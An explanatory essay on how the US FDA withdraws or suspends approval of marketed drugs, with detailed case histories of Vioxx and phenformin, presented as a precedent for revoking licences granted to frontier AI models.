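# Withdrawing approved drugs as a precedent for revoking permissions for frontier AI

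## How an approved drug is removed from the US market

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only while an approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is in effect. The FDA can take back that approval through a formal decision called withdrawal of approval. A recall, by contrast, removes particular faulty batches and leaves the permission to sell intact. Withdrawals have often been slow and bitterly contested, and many drugs have left the market only because their makers pulled them. This half-century of drug withdrawals bears on what would happen if a regulator licensed a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and later had reason to revoke the licence.

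A frontier AI licence here means a public authority's permission to offer a particular model, granted after the authority reviews evidence about it. A developer may not offer the model without this licence. The authority could suspend the licence or permanently revoke it. Revocation is the counterpart of withdrawing a drug's approval.

### The grounds for withdrawal

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) governs the removal of approved drugs. Section 505 forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The company that holds the approval is called the sponsor. Under the original Act, officials could suspend an application already in effect if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe. In 1962 Congress added a requirement that drugs be effective and applied it to drugs already on sale. Since then, as the Supreme Court explained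 in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), FDA has had to withdraw any earlier approval that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness.

The current grounds stand in section 505(e), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes FDA, and FDA exercises it in ordinary cases. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary "shall" withdraw approval on finding any of the following:

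- Clinical experience, tests or other scientific data show that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use for which FDA approved it.
- New evidence, weighed together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
- New information, weighed together with the old, leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its labelling claims.
- The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.
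- The sponsor failed to file certain patent information within 30 days of a written notice.

"Substantial evidence" here means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its labelling claims. FDA may accept one such trial if other evidence confirms it.

Apart from the patent item, the grounds differ in what FDA must establish. FDA needs evidence of danger to find a drug unsafe, but it can find a drug "not shown to be safe" with only enough new evidence to undo the earlier showing of safety. A drug can therefore lose its approval without proof that it hurts people. The effectiveness ground likewise requires only enough new evidence to undo the earlier showing of effectiveness. A material untrue statement in the application is enough for withdrawal, even if the drug works.

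Section 505(e) also lists grounds on which the Secretary "may" withdraw approval, mostly concerning the sponsor's conduct. They cover repeated or deliberate failure to keep records or make reports, refusal to let officials see those records, inadequate manufacturing controls, and misleading labelling. For manufacturing and labelling, the sponsor first gets written notice and a reasonable time to fix the problem. FDA's regulation, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds other grounds, such as clinical trials that did not adequately protect their human subjects.

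### The ordinary route

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) both approves drugs and proposes their withdrawal. CDER's director starts a case by publishing a notice of opportunity for a hearing, which states the grounds for withdrawal and invites the sponsor to contest them. Under the hearing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the sponsor has 30 days from publication to request a hearing and 60 days to submit the studies it relies on. CDER still followed this timetable at the end of April 2026, when it proposed to withdraw Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammatory disease of the blood vessels, on the grounds that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness and its application contained untrue statements. The notice in the Federal Register gave the sponsor until 1 June to request a hearing and until 29 June to submit its data.

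A sponsor that misses the 30-day deadline waives the hearing, and the FDA Commissioner issues a final order. To get a hearing, a sponsor that meets the deadline must also identify a genuine and substantial dispute about facts. When the case concerns effectiveness, it may rely only on adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, unless FDA has previously waived that requirement for a study. It must submit all such studies of the drug, including unfavourable analyses, and explain point by point how each study meets FDA's criteria. Doctors' testimonials do not help at this stage. If the request plainly raises no real factual dispute, the Commissioner can enter summary judgment and withdraw approval without a hearing, after explaining why each study falls short. CDER staff who recommended denying a hearing may not advise the Commissioner on that decision. The sponsor can challenge the denial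 in court.

When the Commissioner grants a hearing, it resembles a trial conducted mostly on paper. *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing* (1979), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The Commissioner, a delegate from the Commissioner's office or an administrative law judge presides. Before the notice of hearing appears, the director of CDER must put the relevant factual documents from the center's files on the public docket, whether they help or hurt CDER's case. The other participants then have 60 days to do the same. Witnesses testify under oath, largely in writing, and the presiding officer allows oral cross-examination when written methods would not bring out the facts. Briefs are usually due within 45 days after the hearing closes. The presiding officer then files an initial decision, which becomes final unless a participant appeals to the Commissioner or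 the Commissioner chooses to review it. Participants have 60 days to file objections to the initial decision and another 60 to reply to each other's objections. The Commissioner may adopt the decision, replace it or send the case back for more work.

The periods these rules set in days add up to 285, or more than nine months, if everyone uses the full time: 60 for the sponsor's studies, 60 for disclosure, 45 for briefs, and 120 for objections and replies. This total excludes the steps most likely to cause delay. The Commissioner must rule on the hearing request, the presiding officer must schedule and hold the hearing, and each must write a decision. The regulations' only deadline for the ruling and the two decisions is "as soon as possible".

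Congress set deadlines for deciding applications for new drugs, but section 505(e) contains no such deadlines for withdrawing approval. FDA must either approve a new drug or offer the applicant a hearing within 180 days of the filing, unless the applicant agrees to more time. The applicant has 30 days to request the hearing, which must start within 90 days of the end of that period unless both sides agree otherwise. FDA must then issue its order within 90 days of the date set for final briefs.

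The drug stays on sale during this process because the Secretary may withdraw approval only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Until a final order takes effect, the approval stands, the sponsor can ship the drug and doctors can prescribe it. CDER can notify makers of generic copies at the outset, but the generics' approvals also last until FDA acts on them.

The sponsor has 60 days after the final order to appeal to a federal court of appeals, but under the U.S. Code an appeal does not put the order on hold unless the court specifically says so. The sponsor must also ask FDA for a stay before asking a judge for one. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. "Substantial evidence" here has its ordinary meaning in administrative law and does not refer to the number of clinical trials. The court will consider new evidence only if it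 is material and the sponsor had a good reason for not producing it earlier. A sponsor that wants to keep selling therefore gains far more from delay before the order, while sales are still lawful, than from litigation after it.

### Accelerated approval

Congress provided a faster way to withdraw drugs that were approved on provisional evidence. Accelerated approval, under section 506(c) of the Act, is for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions where patients have an unmet need. FDA can approve such a drug if its effect on a surrogate endpoint or an intermediate clinical endpoint is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for what patients care about. In return, the sponsor must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug provides the predicted benefit.

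FDA may withdraw approval by expedited procedures if the trial fails to verify the benefit. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*, it may also do so if the sponsor does not conduct the required study with due diligence, if there is other evidence that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective", or if the sponsor's promotion of the drug is false or misleading.

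*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the procedure under FDA's regulation for these cases, 21 CFR 314.530. Witten, a senior FDA official, presided over the hearing on Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The sponsor has 15 days after receiving CDER's notice to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its data, for a total of 45 days, compared with 60 under the ordinary procedure. The less formal public hearing saves more time. An advisory committee of outside experts listens, asks questions and gives its advice, and the agency then makes a final decision, without a trial-style exchange of testimony or 120 days of objections and replies.

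Even for this procedure, the regulation sets no deadline for FDA to hold the hearing or to decide afterwards. Congress amended the process in December 2022, and the sponsor's rights now include a meeting with the Commissioner or a designee and a written appeal, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*. The drug remains on sale during an expedited case, as it does during an ordinary one.

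### Emergency suspension and voluntary withdrawal

Only one power in section 505(e) lets the government stop sales of a drug before offering the sponsor a hearing. If the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend approval immediately, but must then promptly notify the sponsor and offer an expedited hearing. The suspension is formally temporary. FDA follows it with a proposal to withdraw approval, and the Secretary must reinstate approval if the facts turn out to favour the drug.

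Congress took the unusual step of barring the Secretary from delegating this power. The FDA Commissioner can run an ordinary withdrawal from beginning to end but cannot order an emergency suspension. Neither can the CDER scientists who are likely to spot the danger, so they have to persuade the Secretary, a member of the cabinet. Secretaries have seldom ordered a suspension. The best-known case is the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

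A sponsor can also stop selling a drug on its own, without a finding from anyone. The U.S. Code's *Prompt Reports of Marketing Status* requires it to notify the government and give its reason. Stopping sales does not cancel the approval. The Code of Federal Regulations provides two procedures for doing that. In one, a sponsor that no longer markets a drug asks FDA to withdraw the approval, and FDA does so if none of the grounds for a contested withdrawal applies. The sponsor gives up its hearing but keeps the right to apply again.

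FDA starts the other procedure by telling the sponsor that it believes a problem is serious enough for the drug to leave the market, and asking it to waive the hearing and remove the product. If the sponsor agrees, FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a notice that briefly summarizes both sides' views of the reasons. This is called voluntary withdrawal, but the sponsor is under pressure to agree because it knows that CDER can open a contested case if it refuses. The sponsor also knows that a contested case can take a long time, which gives it some room to bargain.

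### Who must prove what

Before approval, the sponsor has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under section 505(d), FDA must refuse an application if the safety tests were inadequate, if their results do not show that the drug is safe, if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe, or if substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking.

After approval, the legal burden of proving safety and effectiveness mostly stays with the sponsor, although Section 505(e) does not explicitly assign a burden of proof to either side. The Secretary must make a finding before an approval can end, and for the "not shown to be safe" and effectiveness grounds, that finding must draw on new information. FDA cannot withdraw approval on these grounds just by reassessing the old file, but it only has to find that proof is lacking. Once there is new information, the issue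 is whether the evidence as a whole still supports the drug, and a gap in that evidence counts against the sponsor. FDA must establish a positive fact only if it withdraws approval because the drug is actually unsafe or the application contains an untrue statement.

FDA's hearing regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations, is more explicit. In most hearings under those rules, whoever proposes an order has to prove the case for it. When a hearing concerns a drug's safety or effectiveness, however, a participant who contests withdrawal "has the burden of proof in establishing safety or effectiveness or both". That participant keeps the burden in a proceeding to revoke approval.

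This rule is a regulation, which FDA could amend. It governs formal evidentiary hearings, whereas hearings under 21 CFR 314.530 follow a different part of the code. It probably does not cover disputes over whether an application contained untrue statements, so CDER would have to prove such an allegation under the general rule. For accelerated approvals, the sponsor's position is weak even without the regulation, because FDA can withdraw approval if a confirmatory trial merely fails to verify the benefit.

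The statute therefore places fairly specific duties on a sponsor after approval. The sponsor must keep the required records, make the required reports and let officials inspect them. It must correct inadequate manufacturing or misleading labelling once FDA has given written notice. Under accelerated approval, it must also carry out its confirmatory study with due diligence. Section 505(e) does not require the sponsor to prove again every few years that the drug is safe and effective. An ordinary approval has no expiry date, so it continues if nobody produces new information.

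For that reason, most of the practical work falls on FDA. Its staff have to notice the problem, collect the evidence, draft a notice that will survive a challenge and answer the sponsor's arguments. The Makena hearing illustrates the work involved. Both sides agreed that the confirmatory trial had not verified the drug's benefit, which alone was legally enough to permit withdrawal. The sponsor argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk than those in the original study, and Witten describes CDER's response. Its staff checked whether risk factors had changed the drug's effect in the original trial, then searched the confirmatory trial for any subgroup of women who had benefited. They compared the rate of premature birth in the placebo group with rates in American epidemiological studies, examined birth weights to test the sponsor's doubts about data from Russia and Ukraine, and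 reviewed the wider medical literature. They also reran one of the sponsor's new analyses on the original trial and could not reproduce the result.

Some of this supported CDER's separate claim that the evidence as a whole did not show Makena to be effective. But under section 506(c) FDA "may" withdraw an accelerated approval, whereas under section 505(e) it "shall" withdraw an approval on that section's main grounds. CDER could therefore win the legal point on the confirmatory trial and still have to convince the agency's leadership to withdraw the approval.

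## Vioxx: a company withdraws what the regulator left on sale

FDA never published a notice of opportunity for a hearing on the painkiller Vioxx, so CDER never had to argue for withdrawing it. Merck, the sponsor, took Vioxx off sale worldwide on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after a large trial had linked the drug to heart attacks. In the meantime, FDA asked for more data, negotiated a new label and approved further uses.

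### Approval in May 1999

Vioxx (rofecoxib) belongs to the same family of anti-inflammatory painkillers as ibuprofen and naproxen. The older drugs block both COX-2, an enzyme that drives pain and swelling, and COX-1, an enzyme that protects the stomach and helps blood to clot. Blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks COX-2 but largely spares COX-1. A drug that spared the stomach was valuable, because stomach bleeding linked to this family of painkillers killed 15,000 Americans a year, according to an estimate cited by Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin.

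The same design raised a worry about the heart. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, explains why in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from clumping into clots. Vioxx does not do this, and in 1996 Merck scientists expected it to look worse than aspirin-like drugs in a trial that counted heart attacks. By April 1998 they also knew of evidence that drugs like Vioxx reduce prostacyclin, a substance that keeps platelets from clumping. If so, Vioxx might cause heart attacks as well as fail to prevent them.

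FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review, for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual pain. Merck had submitted data on about 5,000 patients, which is a lot for a new drug, but few had taken it for long. Psaty counted 381 who had taken the 25 mg dose for more than a year. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke, against 1 of 412 on placebo. The comparison was inconclusive because the placebo group had only one event, and FDA's medical reviewer wrote that settling the matter would take a larger database.

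Senator John Breaux asked how FDA could approve a drug while its reviewer was writing that. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in FDA's Office of New Drugs, answered that open safety questions are normal at approval, and that seeing no evidence of a risk in 5,000 patients had been "pretty reassuring".

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck had started a much larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 to find out whether Vioxx prevented serious stomach trouble. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. The trial had no placebo group because that would have meant leaving people in pain for months. It excluded people who were taking aspirin or had recently had heart trouble, and it followed patients for eight months on average.

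Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 serious stomach or upper-gut events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But they also had 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.15 on naproxen, a fivefold difference. Psaty said that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, they would have about 24 fewer stomach events, 8 of them severe, and 6 more heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while people usually recover completely from the stomach events.

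When Merck saw the VIGOR results in March 2000, it concluded that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had done no harm. This was plausible, because naproxen taken twice a day inhibits platelets somewhat as aspirin does. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether naproxen had lowered the heart attack rate or Vioxx had raised it. Merck also checked two placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment and found no difference in cardiovascular events.

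Naproxen and chance might each have explained part of the fivefold difference in heart attacks, but naproxen was unlikely to explain all of it. To do so, it would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25% to 30%, and Psaty cited observational studies that put naproxen's benefit at about 15% to 20%. Merck nonetheless issued a press release in 2001 about the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx. FDA's advertising division called the claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September.

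FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and convened its advisory committee in February 2001, but the new label did not appear until 11 April 2002. Kweder conceded that such a change normally takes several months at most, and explained that Merck was still supplying data from other trials. The new label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, but under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". It also included the reassuring Alzheimer's figures. At about the same time, FDA approved Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis at 25 mg.

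According to the committee's chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, some 20 million Americans took Vioxx at some point, and Merck spent $160 million advertising it directly to consumers. Worldwide sales were $2.5 billion in 2003. About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck withdrew Vioxx because of the results of APPROVe, a trial testing whether three years of the drug would stop bowel polyps from coming back. Merck had begun the trial in February 2000, a month before it saw the VIGOR results. It later agreed with FDA on a plan to count cardiovascular events in APPROVe and two other placebo-controlled trials. Kweder credited FDA's vigilance for the eventual finding, which is fair with respect to that plan, but Merck had started the trial before then.

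Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues published the results in 2005 as *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. They had assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose, and 1,299 to placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, against 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Because the comparison was with placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference.

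The independent board monitoring the trial called Merck on the evening of 23 September 2004, about eight weeks before treatment was due to end. Merck told FDA on 28 September that it had decided to withdraw the drug, and announced the worldwide withdrawal on 30 September, a week after the call.

In a statement that appears in PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004), Merck wrote that "it would have been possible to continue to market Vioxx" with the new data on the label. It said it withdrew the drug anyway because patients had alternatives and the data raised questions. The news cut Merck's market value by about $26 billion that morning.

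Merck was probably right that it had a choice. If CDER had moved to withdraw approval, Merck could have contested the case and kept selling Vioxx in the meantime. The quick withdrawal therefore depended on Merck's willingness to give up one of its most important products, which it had spent four years defending. Psaty thought Merck had "an almost insurmountable conflict of interest" over whether and when to withdraw Vioxx, and wanted independent reviewers to make such decisions.

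### Graham's testimony

The harshest account of FDA's role came from David Graham, associate director for science in its Office of Drug Safety, the part of CDER that studies drugs already on the market. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the senators that Vioxx might be the worst drug-safety catastrophe in history and that FDA, as then organised, could not prevent another.

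Graham had become worried after VIGOR and spent almost three years on a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type, patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and patients on the ordinary dose had 1.5 times the risk. In August 2004 Graham drafted a conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose at all, and managers objected. Graham described pressure and a threat to block the presentation, but FDA wrote that reviewers had pointed out that the label already discouraged long use of the high dose, and that Graham had revised the conclusions voluntarily. Also in August, FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September, by Graham's account, a manager from the drug safety office called the study "a scientific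 rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

Graham attributed this to a structural problem. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, was also responsible for acting against it. The Office of Drug Safety had no regulatory power and first had to persuade the division that had approved the drug. Graham argued that reviewers who have declared a drug safe and effective tend to respond to evidence against it with denial. Graham's other examples included the diabetes drug Rezulin and the bowel drug Lotronex.

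The other complaint was about standards of evidence. Reviewers usually approve a drug only if they are 95% certain that it works, which protects patients from useless drugs. Graham said CDER then demanded the same certainty of harm before it would treat an approved drug as unsafe, which protects the drug instead of patients. The studies needed to reach that level are often too large to run. Graham asked the senators to imagine a pistol with 90 bullets in its 100 chambers. By CDER's standard it would count as unloaded, because the chance of it firing is below 95%.

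Graham's pistol analogy is not quite right statistically. A result that meets the usual 95% threshold would seldom turn up if the drug were harmless, which is different from a 95% chance that the drug does harm. But he is right that if reviewers set aside every warning that falls short of the threshold, they will leave some dangerous drugs on sale. The law doesn't require this habit of CDER's, since it allows a drug to be withdrawn when it is "not shown to be safe".

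It's less clear that this habit explains FDA's delay over Vioxx. VIGOR's result passed the 95% threshold comfortably. The delay came from a dispute over what the result meant and whether it applied to the lower doses that most patients took. At those doses, the demand for firm proof probably did matter. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that FDA had not recognised a problem at the usual dose until APPROVe.

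### FDA's reply, and how many people Vioxx harmed

Kweder defended the decision and the system. After VIGOR, FDA had looked for a similar risk at lower doses and found none in the Alzheimer's trials or in a three-month trial of about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis. In Graham's own study, she said, the ordinary dose of Vioxx carried a risk similar to that of naproxen and diclofenac, two older painkillers that stayed on sale. Vioxx was also the only drug in its family with a clearly proven benefit for the stomach. She rejected the idea that FDA had grown too close to industry, saying it had withdrawn a steady 2.7% of approved drugs for decades. She thought the system worked very well, but when Senator Max Baucus questioned her, she did not object to an independent drug safety office.

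The sharpest disagreement was over the death toll. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30% to 40% of the victims had probably died, which implies about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Graham calculated the range by applying the increases in risk from VIGOR and APPROVe to Americans' use of the drug. Using the smaller increases from the Kaiser study gave nearly 28,000 cases, a figure Graham called extremely conservative.

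Kweder replied that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. She also said that equal numbers of patients had died in the two arms of the VIGOR trial. Gilmartin called all such estimates speculation.

Kweder's objection is partly right. Nobody counted these cases, and nobody could have, since a heart attack that Vioxx causes looks like any other. But that is true of most estimates of harm from a common disease, and it's no reason to put the number at zero. The better question is how much the inputs could move it:

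- The number of extra cases depends on how far the relative risk exceeds 1. In APPROVe the confidence interval allows anything from 19% extra risk to 211%, an elevenfold range.
- VIGOR compared a double dose of Vioxx with naproxen. If naproxen protected the heart even slightly, applying VIGOR's ratio to the public overstates the harm.
- The Kaiser comparison with Celebrex errs the other way if Celebrex also raises the risk, because it hides whatever danger the two drugs share.
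- The deaths are shakier than the cases. Bresalier and colleagues found similar mortality in the two arms of APPROVe, as Kweder said of VIGOR, although neither trial was designed to compare deaths.

In APPROVe, cardiovascular risk in the Vioxx and placebo groups seemed to diverge only after 18 months. Merck relied heavily on this, since it would mean that short-term users had run little risk. Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, later followed up most of the patients for at least a year after treatment stopped. They counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio did not change much over time, and the data were compatible with a risk that began early, which weakens Merck's best argument that the drug had harmed few people.

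So it is reasonable to believe that Vioxx caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States, but much less reasonable to rely on either end of Graham's range. In 2026 a group of Dutch researchers suggested a possible 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide, by multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. This cruder estimate is far too high, because patients in that trial were meant to take Vioxx every day for three years, while many of the 80 million took it for a few weeks.

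### When the danger could have been known

Merck and FDA both maintained that nobody could have known before September 2004. Several groups have since tested this claim against the data available at each date.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) combined the randomised trials of Vioxx into a running total, in order of completion. According to a German summary, rheuma-online's *Hinterher ist man immer klüger*, the trials had included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks by the end of 2000, and the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.30. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Vioxx could have come off the market years earlier if Merck or the regulators had kept such a total.

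Their breakdown by comparison drug, published in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, makes that conclusion look less secure. The relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen but only 1.04 against placebo, which roughly matched what Merck had been saying. But the confidence interval for the placebo figure ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so the data were also compatible with a threefold risk. Merck treated the lack of a visible difference as evidence of safety, but the placebo trials had too few heart attacks to support that.

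A later analysis avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. As HCPLive reported, Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 Merck trials with 20,152 participants. By December 2000, when 21 of the trials were complete, patients on Vioxx had suffered more clots and deaths than those on placebo, but chance could still explain the difference. By April 2002, the month of the label change, the excess was 39% and chance was an unlikely explanation. Ross's group counted any death and any clot-related event that investigators had reported, a broader measure than Merck's confirmed events. Still, Merck had the data needed to find this excess more than two years before it withdrew the drug.

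In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, the Dutch group, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), examined the records of British general practitioners. Among people who had taken Vioxx, they found 3,218 who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004, and they analysed these cases in two ways.

The researchers first matched the cases with 10,745 other Vioxx users of the same age and sex, at the same practice and at the same time. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped more than six months earlier. They then repeated the analysis using only the data available after one year on the market, two years, and so on. The increase in risk became statistically significant after three years.

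The other design, a case-crossover study, compared patients' use of Vioxx in the three months before their heart attack with their own use in earlier periods. If the drug were harmless, use should have been no more common in those three months, but 42% of patients had taken it then, against 29% in the earlier periods. This gave an 83% higher risk overall, and a significant signal after two years.

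The second anniversary of the British launch was in May 2001, over a year after VIGOR, so the records would not have given the first warning. But neither design used naproxen patients as the comparison, so the records would have offered a check on the naproxen explanation eleven months before the American label changed.

The two-year figure is somewhat doubtful, however, because early in a drug's life more patients take it each month, so they are more likely to be taking it in any later period, whether or not it harms them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates the case-crossover estimate, and use probably rises fastest in the first two years. The matched design avoids most of this problem because it compares people at the same date. Its estimate after two years was 1.48, almost the same as the 1.46 that counted as a signal a year later, but its interval of 0.95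 to 2.32 just missed significance. Graham's complaint about the 95% threshold is persuasive in this case.

The records also contain no over-the-counter painkillers or aspirin, and probably miss some heart failure. They showed no difference between high and low doses, although Graham's study had found a large difference. The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator watching thousands of drug and disease combinations would also have met false alarms.

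Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, got an even earlier date, the third quarter of 2000, from seven European databases covering 30 million people. Their method did not correct for other differences between patients, and they warned that access to the data might have added a delay of six months to a year. Regulators actually relied on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and few doctors suspect a pill when an elderly patient with arthritis has a heart attack. They also found that the World Health Organization's database of such reports gave no signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Vioxx had been withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx. About 93% of these heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people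 reported them only after the publicity.

FDA seems to have had good reason for alarm in 2000, and by the spring of 2002 someone with access to all of Merck's trials could probably have made a strong case for withdrawal. It is harder to say whether CDER could have won a contested case at that point.

### The 2005 votes and the 2007 Act

Outside experts might not have backed CDER either. In February 2005 FDA asked 32 advisers about Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra, another painkiller of the same type. All 32 agreed that the three drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They then voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on the market, 17 to 13 to keep Bextra, with two abstentions, and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The votes came five months after APPROVe, when the naproxen explanation had been discredited and Graham's estimate had been widely reported.

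Merck never brought Vioxx back. In April 2005, despite the narrow vote to keep Bextra on sale, FDA asked the drug's sponsor, Pfizer, to withdraw it, citing rare but severe skin reactions as well as the heart risk. Pfizer complied, so Bextra also left the market without a contested hearing. Celebrex stayed on the market with a boxed warning.

Congress responded with the *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act* (2007), which addressed several weaknesses that Vioxx had exposed. Before the Act, FDA had to negotiate the wording of a label, and its main threat if talks failed was withdrawal, which was slow. Under the Act, FDA can notify a sponsor of new safety information that belongs on the label. The sponsor has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed, and discussions should last no more than another 30. FDA then has 15 days to order the change, and the sponsor has 15 days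 to comply. These steps add up to about three months, whereas the Vioxx label change took 22 months after FDA received the VIGOR results.

The Act also lets FDA require a new study or trial after approval if signs of a serious risk emerge and existing surveillance can't resolve them. If FDA had had this power in 2000, it could have demanded a trial designed to measure heart attacks instead of waiting for one about polyps. Under the Act, FDA can also restrict how doctors prescribe a risky drug and how pharmacies dispense it, and it can fine sponsors that disobey up to $10 million in a single proceeding. The Act also requires sponsors to register most trials publicly and post their results.

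Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching medical records, with data on 100 million patients by July 2012. The system, called Sentinel, held data on 178 million health plan members by 2016, according to Patadia and colleagues. It is meant to catch harm that doctors don't report.

These powers gave FDA more options short of withdrawal, but Congress changed much less about withdrawal itself. It set no deadline for contested cases and did not create the independent safety office that Psaty and Grassley had called for.

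## Emergency suspensions: phenformin in 1977 and two products in 2025

Merck could take Vioxx off sale within a week because it didn't need anyone's permission. The government can move almost as fast when the law lets it stop sales first and hear the arguments later. It suspended sales of the diabetes drug phenformin this way in 1977 and the vaccine Ixchiq in August 2025. In July 2025, FDA also asked the maker of the gene therapy Elevidys to stop shipping it. The company refused, then agreed three days later. A week after that, FDA allowed it to resume shipments for some patients.

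### Phenformin

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes who did not depend on insulin and could not or would not eat less. In some, it caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. By 1977, sales had ended in Norway and Canada, and several American hospital clinics had stopped using the drug. The FDA's advisory committee had unanimously recommended its removal in October 1976. Its manufacturers argued that a label change in January 1977 would reduce the danger.

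In *Forsham v. Califano*, a challenge to the drug's removal, Judge Corcoran (1977) described what happened next. On 22 April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, to suspend phenformin as an imminent hazard. Two weeks later FDA's Bureau of Drugs, the forerunner of CDER, opened an ordinary withdrawal case, with hearings due to start in October. In May FDA held a separate public hearing on the petition, where the drug's makers and several diabetes specialists spoke. Califano suspended the approvals on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

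The Bureau of Drugs had estimated that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 people a month. Per user, this made it 5 to 80 times as deadly as other widely used drugs that kill some patients even when doctors use them properly. The ordinary withdrawal proceeding would take another six to twelve months, and phenformin could kill 10 to 700 people in that time. Califano did not need to narrow these wide ranges, because even the low estimate of about one death a week was hard to justify if most users could switch to insulin or a stricter diet.

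Califano considered five things:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings ran their course
- how likely that harm was
- what immediate removal would do to current patients, given the other treatments and the steps needed to switch
- how likely FDA was to withdraw the drug in the end anyway
- whether anything short of suspension would protect the public

He gave the makers 90 days to end general marketing, so that patients could change treatment in an orderly way, and allowed limited distribution to the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Based on the Bureau's figures, there would have been 12 to 180 more deaths during the wind-down if use had stayed level, though use presumably fell as doctors moved patients to other treatments.

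Seven diabetes specialists and six patients sued. They argued that the hazard could hardly be imminent when the evidence was old and Califano had taken months to act. They also objected to the 90-day delay. Corcoran disagreed. He borrowed a test from pesticide cases, under which a hazard is imminent if there is a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during" the ordinary proceedings, even if there is no crisis. Under this test, an emergency is easier to show when proceedings are slower, because more people will be harmed before the proceedings end.

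Corcoran accepted the old data because, according to FDA, its staff had worked out the size of the risk only when they re-examined the data after the May hearing. He allowed the 90 days because under the law the Secretary "may" suspend approval immediately, which also permits a more gradual suspension.

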